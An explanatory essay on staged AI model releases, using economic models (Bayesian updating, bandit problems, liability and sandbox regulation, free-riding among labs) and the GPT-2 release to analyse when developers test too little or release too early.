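# Staged AI Deployment as Experimentation: When Labs Learn Too Little About Risks, and What Disclosure Rules Change

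## Staged releases and learning by trial

In a staged deployment, a developer releases an AI model to successively larger or less restricted groups and decides after each stage whether to continue, change the model or withdraw it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, have used this approach since 2019. Tests before release leave much unknown about how a model behaves across millions of requests and what malicious users manage to do with it. Each stage exposes more people to the model and produces evidence about its dangers.

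That evidence is rarely useful only to the developer that produced it. Several companies build similar models at the same time, so an accident at one company, or a long period without accidents, is informative about the others' models. Economists call this strategic experimentation, a game in which several parties try an uncertain option and each learns from the others' results. The theory offers reasons why developers might test too little, wait for each other or release too early.

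### From internal use to open weights

A full sequence has five steps, though many releases skip some. In the first, the company's staff use the model for their own work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

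In gradual release, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines it, outside testers get access next. They can be independent auditors or expert red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Developers can use the findings to make safety fixes before the public has access.

The third group is selected customers. The developer chooses who gets access, can turn away high-risk uses and can revoke access later. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that outsiders can still get access, because users share passwords and screens, and those who hold a copy of the model can pass it on.

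The next stage is general access through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). The audience is now very large, but the model still runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can monitor usage, update safety filters, cut off a user or shut the whole system down, all of which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists as options for hosted models.

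The last step is to publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. Anyone can then download, modify and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that websites can take a dangerous model down, which stops casual users, but that determined users will find a copy elsewhere and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. If an open model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the remaining option is to protect everything around it, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls "ecosystem-level responses".

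So a bad result during the first four steps can still change what happens to the model, but after the fifth it can only inform decisions about the next model. A developer may also reach the fifth step by accident. In 2022 Stability AI gave the public hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

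Solaiman found no standard length for a release stage, and thought that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Risk-management guidance, as Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, describes a repeated process rather than a timetable. Developers assess the risk, add safeguards and assess again. If the risk is still too high, they add more safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model.

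### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the standard historical example of a staged release. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given text in coherent prose for a page or so, in four sizes. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (it first gave the figure as 117 million). The 355-million version followed in May and the 774-million version in August. The full 1.5-billion version came out on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported.

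OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model, listing misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abusive posts. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it said the stages were meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. It also considered how soon others would build similar models, and judged that many could already build something like the 355-million-parameter version.

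Meanwhile, research partners got the larger versions early. In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change this plan. Because the plan depended on what OpenAI learned, the staged release was an experiment rather than just slow publication.

OpenAI published several results with the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of texts from three sizes of the model, and the scores out of 10 were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught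 about 95% of the largest model's texts, which the company thought was too few to rely on a detector alone. The company also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

I think that last finding, like any such finding made without knowing total use, is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI could not count how often people used models they had downloaded, and it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. The stages were also unusual because they varied the strength of the model rather than the audience, with each published version released to everyone at once and permanently. Months without known problems from a small model are evidence about a large one only if the danger grows gradually with size.

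### What incident-free use is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a number for this where the inputs are available. Let q be the probability that a model is unsafe, and suppose that before release q = 0.2. A dangerous model causes one serious incident per 100,000 uses on average, at random moments, and a safe model causes none. Write a for the rate at which informative events arrive, here 1/100,000 per use. The probability that a dangerous model gets through n uses without an incident is then e^(−an), and after n quiet uses the probability of danger is

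q(n) = q·e^(−an) / [q·e^(−an) + (1 − q)].

For 100,000 uses, e^(−an) is about 0.368. The numerator is therefore 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.0736 and the denominator is 0.8736, so q falls to 0.084.

| Incident-free uses | Chance that a dangerous model would have caused an incident by then | Probability of danger, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.198 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.184 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.084 |
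| 300,000 | 95% | 0.012 |

A thousand uses by outside testers hardly change q, because a dangerous model would very probably also get through that many without an incident. Testers who look for trouble learn more, because they raise a. If an incident does occur, q jumps to 1 because safe models have none in this example, though real incidents are seldom such clear evidence.

The calculation assumes that people in the trial use the model as later users will, and that somebody notices the incidents. Staged releases tend to violate both assumptions. A hundred thousand requests from vetted business customers may include no attempt at a crime, in which case they provide no evidence about how criminals would use the model. And if only half of incidents are noticed, 100,000 uses with no known incident lower q only to 0.13, rather than 0.084. OpenAI knew neither how many times GPT-2 would be used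 nor what share of misuse it would hear about, so it could not apply the formula.

### Why a losing trial can pay

Deciding whether evidence is worth what it takes to get it is a bandit problem, a repeated choice between an option with known returns and one whose returns the player learns only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. For an AI developer, holding the model back is the known option and letting people use it is the uncertain one.

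In an invented example, general release of a safe model earns the developer $10 million, while general release of a dangerous one earns nothing and leaves the developer with a liability, L, of $50 million. If the probability that the model is dangerous, q, is 0.2, the expected result of general release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, a loss of $2 million. A developer that had to decide immediately would withhold the model, as it would for any q above 1/6 (about 0.167).

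Suppose the developer first runs a limited trial of 100,000 uses. With probability 0.126 there is an incident, and the developer stops. With probability 0.874 there is none, q falls to 0.084, and general release is then worth just under $5 million. The expected value is therefore $4.3 million, compared with zero for holding back, and this difference is the value of the information. The trial is worth running even if it brings in no revenue and does damage the developer has to pay for, as long as its total cost stays under $4.3 million (somewhat less if the delay is long, since later profits count for less).

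A trial can improve the launch decision only if the developer is free to act on the result. A company that will launch on the announced date whatever happens gains nothing for that decision. Neither does a company whose "trial" consists of publishing the model's weights, because it can't recall them.

*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), gives the general version of the result. A player who looked only at the next moment's payoff would stop using the risky machine once the probability that it is bad passed the break-even point. A player who also values learning continues somewhat beyond that point, accepting small losses for what they may reveal. In the strategic version, several players face identical machines and see each other's results. When only bad news can arrive, each player's q falls in quiet times at the rate a·q(1 − q) multiplied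 by the total use of all the players, regardless of whose use it was. Hörner and Skrzypacz call these abstract models with few direct economic applications, so it is unclear how well they fit AI companies.

### Three effects on others

A lone developer that bore every loss and kept every gain from its choices would choose badly only by mistake. But real developers affect other people in ways that their own profits and losses don't reflect.

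First, the developer does not pay for all the harm. Suppose general release of a dangerous model does $100 million of harm to society (D), of which the developer pays $50 million (L), and a safe model is worth $10 million to both the developer and society. The developer then breaks even when q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 0.167, and society breaks even when it is 0.091. If the trial starts at q = 0.2, general release becomes profitable for the developer after about 22,000 incident-free uses, but worthwhile for society only after about 92,000. Between those points, the developer has a motive to release the model even though the expected harm to society exceeds the expected benefit.

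Rivals can also learn from a company's trial without running their own, an effect called information spillover. Suppose a second company has built its model in much the same way, so that if one is dangerous the other is too. The first company's 100,000 quiet uses then lower the second's q to 0.084 as well. Something similar happened in 2019. Any developer could read the Cornell credibility scores, and OpenAI recorded that the startup AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a 345-million-parameter version, which it described as equivalent in size to what others had already made public. A developer that counts only its own gain from a trial will run fewer trials than would be best for the industry as a whole, and a rival that expects free results has a reason to wait for them.

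Developers also take market share from their rivals. If $4 million of the $10 million comes from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good model elsewhere, that $4 million is a transfer, and release adds only $6 million for society. Society's break-even point drops to 0.057, which takes about 143,000 incident-free uses to reach. The developer's own calculation doesn't change, because revenue taken from rivals gives it as much reason to release quickly as any other revenue.

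Developers have reason to release early because they can capture customers and don't pay for some of the harm they cause. They also have reason to run too few trials because they can learn from each other's for free. If each looks after its own profit, they may therefore run fewer trials and open general access earlier than would be best for everyone together. They learn too little if nobody runs a trial that would be worth its cost to all of them jointly. They release too early if they open access while q is still so high that the expected result for society is a loss. Both can happen in one industry, or even at one company, for instance when a developer skips the cheap trial and releases straight to the public.

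Making the developer pay for all the harm would discourage early release, but it can worsen the shortage of learning. If L rises to $100 million in the example, equal to D, the developer's break-even point matches society's (leaving captured customers aside). But the value of the 100,000-use trial to the developer falls from $4.3 million to about $0.6 million, so the developer will not run the trial if it costs $1 million. If the second company sells to a separate market, it would gain about another $0.6 million from the same results, making the trial worth its cost to the two companies together. A subsidy for trials, or lighter liability during them, would lead the developer to run this one. But giving the same relief to a developer that is already in a hurry, without limiting it to the trial stage, would bring general release sooner.

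## One developer alone: release, test or wait

A developer without rivals can't learn from another firm's release or take its customers. It still has to choose whether to release its model, test it first or give it up. That choice can be bad for society because the developer bears only part of the harm and receives only part of the benefit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) solve this case in *AI Safety and Competition* before adding a second firm.

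### Release now or test first

Their model has two periods. A safe technology earns the developer a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market, so all other amounts are multiples of one period's profit. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the developer then pays its liability, L. The probability that the technology is unsafe is q, as before. The developer weights the second period by δ relative to the first, so δ = 1 means it cares about both equally.

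A developer that releases in the first period knows by the end of it whether the technology is safe. If it is, it stays on the market and earns another profit. If not, the developer withdraws it and the harm stops. Early release is therefore worth

(1 − q)(1 + δ) − qL.

The alternative is to spend the first period on beta testing, which here means testing before public release that detects an unsafe technology only some of the time. Write β for the probability of detection (the 100,000-use trial in the earlier example had a β of 0.63). A safe technology never fails the test, so a developer that gets a bad result knows it should drop the project. A good result only lowers q, to q(1 − β)/(1 − βq). If release then looks profitable, the developer goes ahead in the second period. Testing first is worth

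δ[(1 − q) − q(1 − β)L],

or zero if this is negative, because the developer can always give up.

With q = 0.4, L = 2 and δ = 1, early release is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Over a single period it would lose 0.2, so early release is worthwhile only because of what the developer learns from it. If the test detects half of all dangers, testing first is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, and the developer releases immediately. If the test detects 80% of them, testing first is worth 0.44, and the developer tests first. The choice switches when the test detects 75% of dangers (β = 0.75).

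If this developer waits, it gives up an expected first-period profit of 0.6 and avoids an expected first-period liability of 0.8, a gain of 0.2. It still pays an average of 0.8 × (1 − β) for the dangers that the test misses. A better test can therefore delay a release even if the law stays the same. The table gives the developer's choices for other values of q, with L = 2 and δ = 1 throughout.

| Share of dangers the test detects, β | Releases at once if q is | Tests first if q is | Gives up if q is |
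|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | below 0.50 | never | above 0.50 |
| 0.65 | below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.59 | above 0.59 |
| 0.8 | below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| 1 | below 0.33 | above 0.33 | never |

A weak test has no effect. Choi and colleagues show that a developer never tests first if β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.5 here. This cutoff rises with δ, so a developer that cares more about the future needs a better test. This is because early release gives the developer certainty, which is worth more when there is a longer future in which to use it. The developer ignores even a perfect test if q is below a third, because waiting then loses more in profit than it saves in liability.

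The model favors release by assuming that it reveals everything within one period, whereas incident-free use of a real AI model only lowers q. It also favors beta testing by assuming that testing harms nobody and its only drawback is delay, which is plausible for tests inside the company but less so for a trial with real customers.

### How much liability is right

For society, a safe technology is worth 1 + C per period, where C is the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay. An unsafe one costs D, the whole of the harm. Early release is then worth

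(1 − q)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − qD

to society, and testing first is worth

δ[(1 − q)(1 + C) − q(1 − β)D].

Dividing both by 1 + C gives the developer's own two formulas, with D/(1 + C) in the place of L. So if the law sets

L = D/(1 + C),

the developer and society prefer the same option, whatever q, β and δ are. If L is lower than this, the developer releases at values of q at which society would rather test, and goes on with projects that society would rather drop. If L is higher, the developer is too cautious.

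The right liability is less than the full harm whenever consumers benefit, because a developer that paid for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would hold back technologies worth releasing. Full liability made the two break-even points match in the earlier dollar example only because C was zero.

If C = 1 and D = 10, L should be 5. Suppose L is only 2, with q at 0.4 and a test that detects half of all dangers. The developer then releases at once and expects to make 0.4, while society expects to lose 1.6. Society would expect to lose 0.8 even if the developer tested first, so it would do best to give up the technology.

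The right L depends as much on C as on D, and C is hard to measure. If D is 10, the right L is 10 when consumers gain nothing beyond what they pay, and 2 when they gain four times the developer's profit. A company that gives most of its users a free chatbot could argue that C is large and that its liability should therefore be small. The formula also adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people, since the victims of a cyberattack may not use the model the attacker used. With two firms, correct liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm still has its own reasons to hurry or wait.

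### When a release cannot be undone

All these results assume that the developer can withdraw an unsafe technology. The first catastrophe still happens, but there is no second one. If withdrawal is impossible, Choi and colleagues note, the information from early release is worth nothing. An unsafe technology then does its harm in both periods, and early release is worth only

(1 + δ)[(1 − q) − qL].

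With q = 0.4, L = 2 and δ = 1, this is a loss of 0.4 instead of a gain of 0.4. The developer now tests first, even with the test that detects only half of all dangers, because testing first is still worth 0.2. Testing keeps its value because its result arrives before the release.

The change is larger at lower risk. At q = 0.3, a developer that can withdraw the technology releases it at once, with an expected value of 0.8, and would do so even if it had a perfect test. If it cannot withdraw the technology, early release has an expected value of only 0.2, and waiting is better if a test detects more than one danger in six. So a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has reason to run tests that it could sensibly skip before a hosted release.

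A release may be irreversible even if the developer hosts the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools. Once teachers and pupils rely on them, removing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning. The developer could quickly switch off its servers, but by then schools may have reorganised their teaching around the product, and other companies may offer a replacement.

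### Slow adoption and fast growth

Acemoglu and Lensman study adoption across a whole economy rather than a single product launch. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, each sector already using the new technology has some probability of being unable to switch back. While no disaster has happened, q falls at the rate a·q(1 − q), where a is now the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if one is coming.

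Suppose that the new technology produces N per year in a sector and the old one O. The harm after a disaster is d·N per year, with d at least 1, so that the harm is at least as large as the output. Growth rates are g for the new technology and g₀ for the old, r is the discount rate, and s is the probability of being stuck. A planner acting for society should switch the sector to the new technology when

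N − O > q·a·s·[O/(r − g₀) + (d − 1)·N/(r − g)].

The left side is the extra output now. On the right, q·a is the current rate at which a disaster may occur, s is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the brackets contain the present value of the loss in that case, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the harm exceeds the new technology's output.

Early on, q is high and the new technology is only a little better than the old, so few sectors or none should adopt it. As q falls and the productivity gap widens, the planner adds sectors in order of increasing harm. Under reasonable conditions the path is convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and accelerates once a disaster is unlikely. If every sector switched immediately, many would be stuck with the new technology if the disaster came.

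A higher g widens the productivity gap faster, which favours adoption. But harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so losses in a sector stuck with the technology also grow faster. With a discount rate of 4%, harm that starts at 1 per year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. Delay also loses less value as g approaches the discount rate r, because a year's growth in benefits almost offsets a year's discounting. In the limit, the planner adopts nothing while a disaster is still possible.

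Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough figures for AI. They assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year and that the initial q is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, because lesser disasters count too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology will be unable to stop using it. Harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

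Faster growth delays adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm, but not in every sector. With the same figures, the sector where a disaster would do the least harm can adopt under the condition above after about 9 years at the higher growth rate, compared with about 18 at the lower one. By the time the last sector adopts in the fast-growth case, the new technology is nearly three times as productive as the old and q has fallen to about 1.3%.

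These numbers are an illustration, not a timetable. They are based on the assumptions that harm in a stuck sector grows forever and that nobody finds a way to limit it. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The version published a year later under the same title (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is more guarded, calling the optimal path "typically convex" and limiting the growth result to cases in which harm is large and proportional to productivity.

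Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only some of the harm. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a sector that should adopt last may adopt first. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. For a language model, that could mean allowing general access for most purposes while some uses remain barred.

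### Whether anything is learned by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, q falls with time alone, whether or not any sector uses the technology. In the bandit models that Hörner and Skrzypacz survey, the same expression is multiplied by total use, so there is no learning without use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on this difference. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harm.

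In his model a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to fully (1). If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out during the first period equals the level of adoption in that period. At zero adoption the planner learns nothing, so waiting gives up the first period's benefits without improving the decision in the second.

If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt fully or not at all. Let the benefit of full adoption be 1 per period, the harm d, and the weight of the second period again δ. Full adoption is best if q is below (1 + δ)/(d + δ). (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With d = 3, a harmful technology causes a net loss of 2, as in the single-firm example, and with δ = 1 the cutoff is 0.5, the same as for a developer with a useless test. With these values,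 a planner who thinks that q is 0.4 expects a loss in the first period but should still adopt, because adoption will reveal whether the technology is harmful.

If the planner cannot reverse adoption, partial adoption can be best. With the same values and q = 0.25, a planner who cannot learn would adopt fully, while one who can learn by doing should start at 75% and expand if no harm appears. At q = 0.35, a planner who cannot learn would not adopt at all, while one who can should start at about 46%. The prospect of learning therefore lowers first-period adoption for an optimistic planner, meaning one who expects a net benefit even without learning anything, and raises it for a moderately pessimistic one. The table summarises how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a planner who cannot learn.

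| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes from use | Stronger reason to adopt | Less adoption if optimistic, often more if pessimistic |
| Evidence comes without use | No change | Less adoption if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two papers therefore agree about an optimistic planner who cannot reverse adoption, which is close to the case Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. The papers differ on how evidence arrives and how often society can reverse adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they also write that early adoption may speed up learning or add to the risk, and they leave this to later work.

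The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works well where the process in the lab resembles the one outside, as with drugs and building materials, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test could measure what a social media algorithm does to its first users, but not what happens once everybody has adapted to it. The GPT-2 release produced evidence of both kinds. Without a public release, researchers could measure how credible people found the model's texts, but they could learn whether anyone would bother to misuse it only once people were using it.

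Gans was arguing against the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, where disasters arrive at a rate of 5% a year, six months without one lower q from 0.2 to only about 0.196. If time were the only source of evidence, a pause of that length would be almost useless. But the letter asked the laboratories to spend the pause on shared safety protocols, so the pause's value depends on how much that work would have achieved, which the single-firm model represents by how large β becomes during the wait.

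In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This advice is more cautious than the all-or-nothing result in his paper, and closer to both staged deployment and the case in which adoption is hard to reverse. A small trial makes most sense if it teaches nearly as much as a full release, but Gans rules this out in his model by assuming that the chance of discovery is strictly proportional to use.

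### When developer and regulator disagree about the danger

So far, the developer and society have had the same q. In practice they may disagree, even when they see the same evidence. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do if developers are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are.

In the single-firm model, the correct liability can fail to deter a developer whose estimate of q is lower than the regulator's. Let C = 1 and D = 10, so the correct liability L is 5, and let the test detect 80% of dangers. If q is 0.4, as the regulator believes, society loses 1.6 from early release and gains 0.4 from testing first. A developer that shares this estimate tests first. A developer that believes q is 0.1 values early release at 1.3 and testing at 0.8, so it releases at once because it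 thinks it is unlikely to have to pay L.

Raising L doesn't solve this because no single amount makes both developers test. The optimistic developer tests first only if L is above 11.25, but the developer that agrees with the regulator gives up the project if L is above 7.5. The regulator can't tailor L to each developer because it doesn't know their beliefs.

It could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the expected harm. The developer's optimism then wouldn't reduce the tax it expects to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this still goes wrong because of how their beta test works. Unlike the test in the single-firm model, it exposes a chosen number of people to the technology and may harm others. If m people take part, the probability of learning something is (m/K)^k, where K is the number needed to be certain and k is less than 1. With k = 0.5 and K = 10,000,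 a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of producing information, and a test on 2,500 people has a 50% chance. The first participants add the most to this probability, so some testing is always worthwhile when the risk is too high for full release and a later decision can use the result.

The best test size is the one at which one more participant adds as much in information as in expected harm. If N is the population, this gives

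m = K·(k·Λ·N/K)^(1/(1−k)),

up to a maximum of K. Here Λ is the expected gain per person from being able to act on the information later, divided by the expected net loss per participant now. With k = 0.5, doubling Λ makes the best test four times as large.

A tax on expected harm can correct the developer's view of the loss per participant, but not its view of the gain from testing. An optimistic developer thinks good news is likely, so it expects a later release to be profitable more often and values the test more highly. If it overestimates the gain by 50%, it tests on 2.25 times as many people as it should. The regulator could add a further charge to offset this, but the right charge depends on the developer's beliefs. Asking developers what they believe would not help, because optimists would pay a higher charge, so they would all claim to be pessimists. With a single tax rate, the regulator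 can at best get the test size right on average.

Developers in this model test on too many people, whereas the earlier worry was that they run too few trials. The results differ because here the test itself harms outsiders and no rival would benefit from the findings.

The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose limits quantities instead. In the first stage, the regulator estimates the expected harm to the whole population. If the benefits exceed that harm, the developer may release to everyone. If not, it may only run a beta test, which regulators call a sandbox, with no more participants than is best for society. In the second stage, everyone sees the result, and the regulator either allows release to everyone or orders the developer to withdraw.

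The regulator doesn't need to know developers' beliefs for this to work, because every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each wants a test at least as large as the limit allows, so each runs the largest test allowed. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might choose a smaller test, and the limit would not make it run a larger one. The rule also works only if the test result is public, and real developers may not publish it unless the law requires them to.

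The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator's first estimate cannot be wrong within it. A real regulator may overestimate the danger and hold back a useful product, or underestimate it and allow the release of a dangerous one untested. Overestimating is easier to correct because a sandbox produces evidence against it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more about the risk than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce damages.

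Limited liability is a separate reason to prefer the two-stage rule. A company can't pay more than it has, so an extension of the model caps the tax in each period at that period's revenue. Taxes on actual harm then fail even if the developer and regulator agree about the danger. In the single-firm example with β = 0.8, a developer that believes q is 0.4 but can pay at most 1 values early release at 0.8 and testing at 0.52, so it releases at once even if the law sets L at the correct 5. The two-stage rule still works here because it doesn't rely on payment after the harm.

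When the first release can't be reversed, the rule reduces to a single decision, in which the regulator allows the technology only if expected benefits exceed expected harm. This may be too simple for AI models, because a developer can test a model on its own servers and publish the weights later. The regulator can still learn from the first stage, but approval in the second stage is final. The regulator should therefore ask for stronger evidence before allowing publication than before allowing a wider hosted release.

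Regulators already use versions of this rule. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes and bans some uses outright, while the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs. Developers also restrict releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, giving limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about risks before a wider release. Under their rule, a regulator would have set the number of users and decided whether to allow the wider release.

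## Why rivals wait for each other's results

Because of information spillover, a lab that tests for a hazard bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. Rivals with similar models can use its results to fix the same hazard, so each lab has a reason to let another run the test. Labs free-ride when they test less, or later, because they expect to learn from others' results.

### One round of safety testing

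Suppose one of four labs can test for a particular hazard. It chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of e²/2, and finds the hazard with probability e. The lab runs the easiest checks first, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Finding the hazard saves the tester 0.2 and each of its three rivals 0.16, which is less because their models differ slightly from the tester's.

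The tester's expected profit from effort e is 0.2e − e²/2. An extra unit of effort brings in 0.2 and costs e, so the tester stops at e = 0.2. A finding is worth 0.2 to the tester and 0.16 to each of the other three labs, or 0.68 in total, so an effort of 0.68 would maximize their combined gain. That gain would be 0.231, about twice the 0.116 they get at the tester's choice.

Competition for customers can reduce effort further. If each rival that fixes its model takes 0.03 in sales from the tester, a finding costs the tester 0.09 in sales and its effort falls to 0.11. The best effort for the industry is still 0.68, because the rivals gain the sales the tester loses. If the loss were 0.07 per rival, the tester would not test at all unless it could keep the finding to itself.

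Labs put in more effort if an accident at one would damage the whole industry, for example by bringing new restrictions on everyone. If each accident costs every other lab 0.02, a finding that prevents accidents at three rivals saves the tester another 0.06, and its effort rises to 0.26. But the shortfall also grows, because the finding prevents four accidents in total, each of which would have hurt three other labs. That makes it worth another 0.24 to the industry, and the best effort for the industry rises to 0.92.

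In this example only one lab can test. Suppose instead that all four labs can look for the same hazard at once, and let x be the probability that at least one of a lab's rivals finds it. The lab's own finding is then worth 0.2 − 0.16x, because with probability x it would have received 0.16 anyway. If the four labs are identical, each chooses an effort of 0.14, less than the 0.2 that a sole tester would choose, and there is a 46% chance that at least one of them finds the hazard. The labs would do best if each chose 0.28, which would raise that chance to 73%.

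The numbers are invented, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives reasons to expect a similar shortfall in real safety research. The results of this research are mostly intangible, such as algorithms, and economists find that intangible assets spill over to other firms more often than tangible ones. A lab must also pay large costs for exploratory research before it knows whether the work will produce anything.

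Some of the benefit of a lab's safety work can also go to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one language-model provider that supplies several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not always reduce safety spending.

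All these comparisons leave out harm to the public. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If the 0.68 included harm to the public, the best level of effort would be higher still.

### Free-riding and encouragement

With only one round, nobody can wait to see what others find. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem to many players who learn from each other over time. Information is then a public good, meaning one player's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Each player is tempted to let the others produce it, which is called the free-rider effect.

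Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, called the encouragement effect. In their model, payoffs fluctuate from moment to moment around an average that depends on whether the option is good, so each new result makes the players slightly more or less optimistic. A player may experiment when it would have given up on its own, because an encouraging result will lead others to experiment, and it will learn from their results too. For example, a lab might try an expensive new way of monitoring its models in the hope that a mildly promising result will persuade three rivals to try it as well.

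The encouragement effect depends on impatience, because the pioneer experiments to get the others' information sooner. Keller and Rady's *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2020) studies players who do not discount the future and who receive a little free information in the background. These players still free-ride, but the encouragement effect disappears.

### When one success settles the question

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) replaced these gradual results with a much simpler kind of evidence in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their examples are drug trials and oil exploration, but labs deciding whether to develop a new safeguard would face a similar choice.

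Each of N labs has one unit of effort to divide at every moment between an established safeguard and a new one. The established safeguard returns s. The new one is either good for every lab or bad for every lab. If it is good, it produces successes at random times, at rate a per unit of effort, with an average return of g, greater than s. If it is bad, it produces nothing. Every lab sees the other labs' efforts and results.

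The probability that the new safeguard is good is p = 1 − q, where q is the probability that it is bad. The first success at any lab raises p to 1, and all the labs switch to the new safeguard permanently. Until then, p falls at the rate a·K·p(1 − p), where K is the labs' total effort on the safeguard. A period without news is therefore discouraging, unlike in the earlier example, where a period without incidents was reassuring.

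A lab working alone gives up s − gp in current returns while it tries the new safeguard. In exchange, it has a success at rate a·p, which is worth an extra g − s per period from then on, or (g − s)/r in present value, where r is the discount rate. With m = r/a, the cost and benefit are equal when

s − gp = p(g − s)/m,

and solving for p gives the belief at which the lab stops, its cutoff belief:

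p₁ = ms/[(m + 1)(g − s) + ms].

If N labs cooperate, each success benefits all of them, so the right side of the first equation is N times as large. The cutoff becomes

p_N = ms/[(m + N)(g − s) + ms].

With m = 1, s = 1 and g = 2, a lab that considered only current returns would stop when p fell to 1/2. A lone lab that also values learning continues until p falls to 1/3, and five cooperating labs continue until it falls to 1/7. These last two thresholds correspond to a probability q of 67% and 86%, respectively, that the safeguard is bad.

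Suppose p starts at 1/2 and the new safeguard is good. A lone lab gives up on it without a success half of the time, but the five cooperating labs do so only one time in six. This is because they are willing to put in about 2.6 times as much total effort before stopping.

Five labs that each look after their own profit stop at 1/3, the same belief as one lab alone. Below 1/3, a lab's own gain from another experiment is less than its cost, so it would continue only if this led the others to do something useful for it. The experiment will probably fail, which makes the others more pessimistic and even less likely to join in. If it succeeds, the others will join in, but the first lab then already knows that the safeguard is good and learns nothing from them. So there is no encouragement effect. (If the conclusive event were an accident instead of a success, a quiet trial would make rivals more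 willing to join in, and this argument would fail.)

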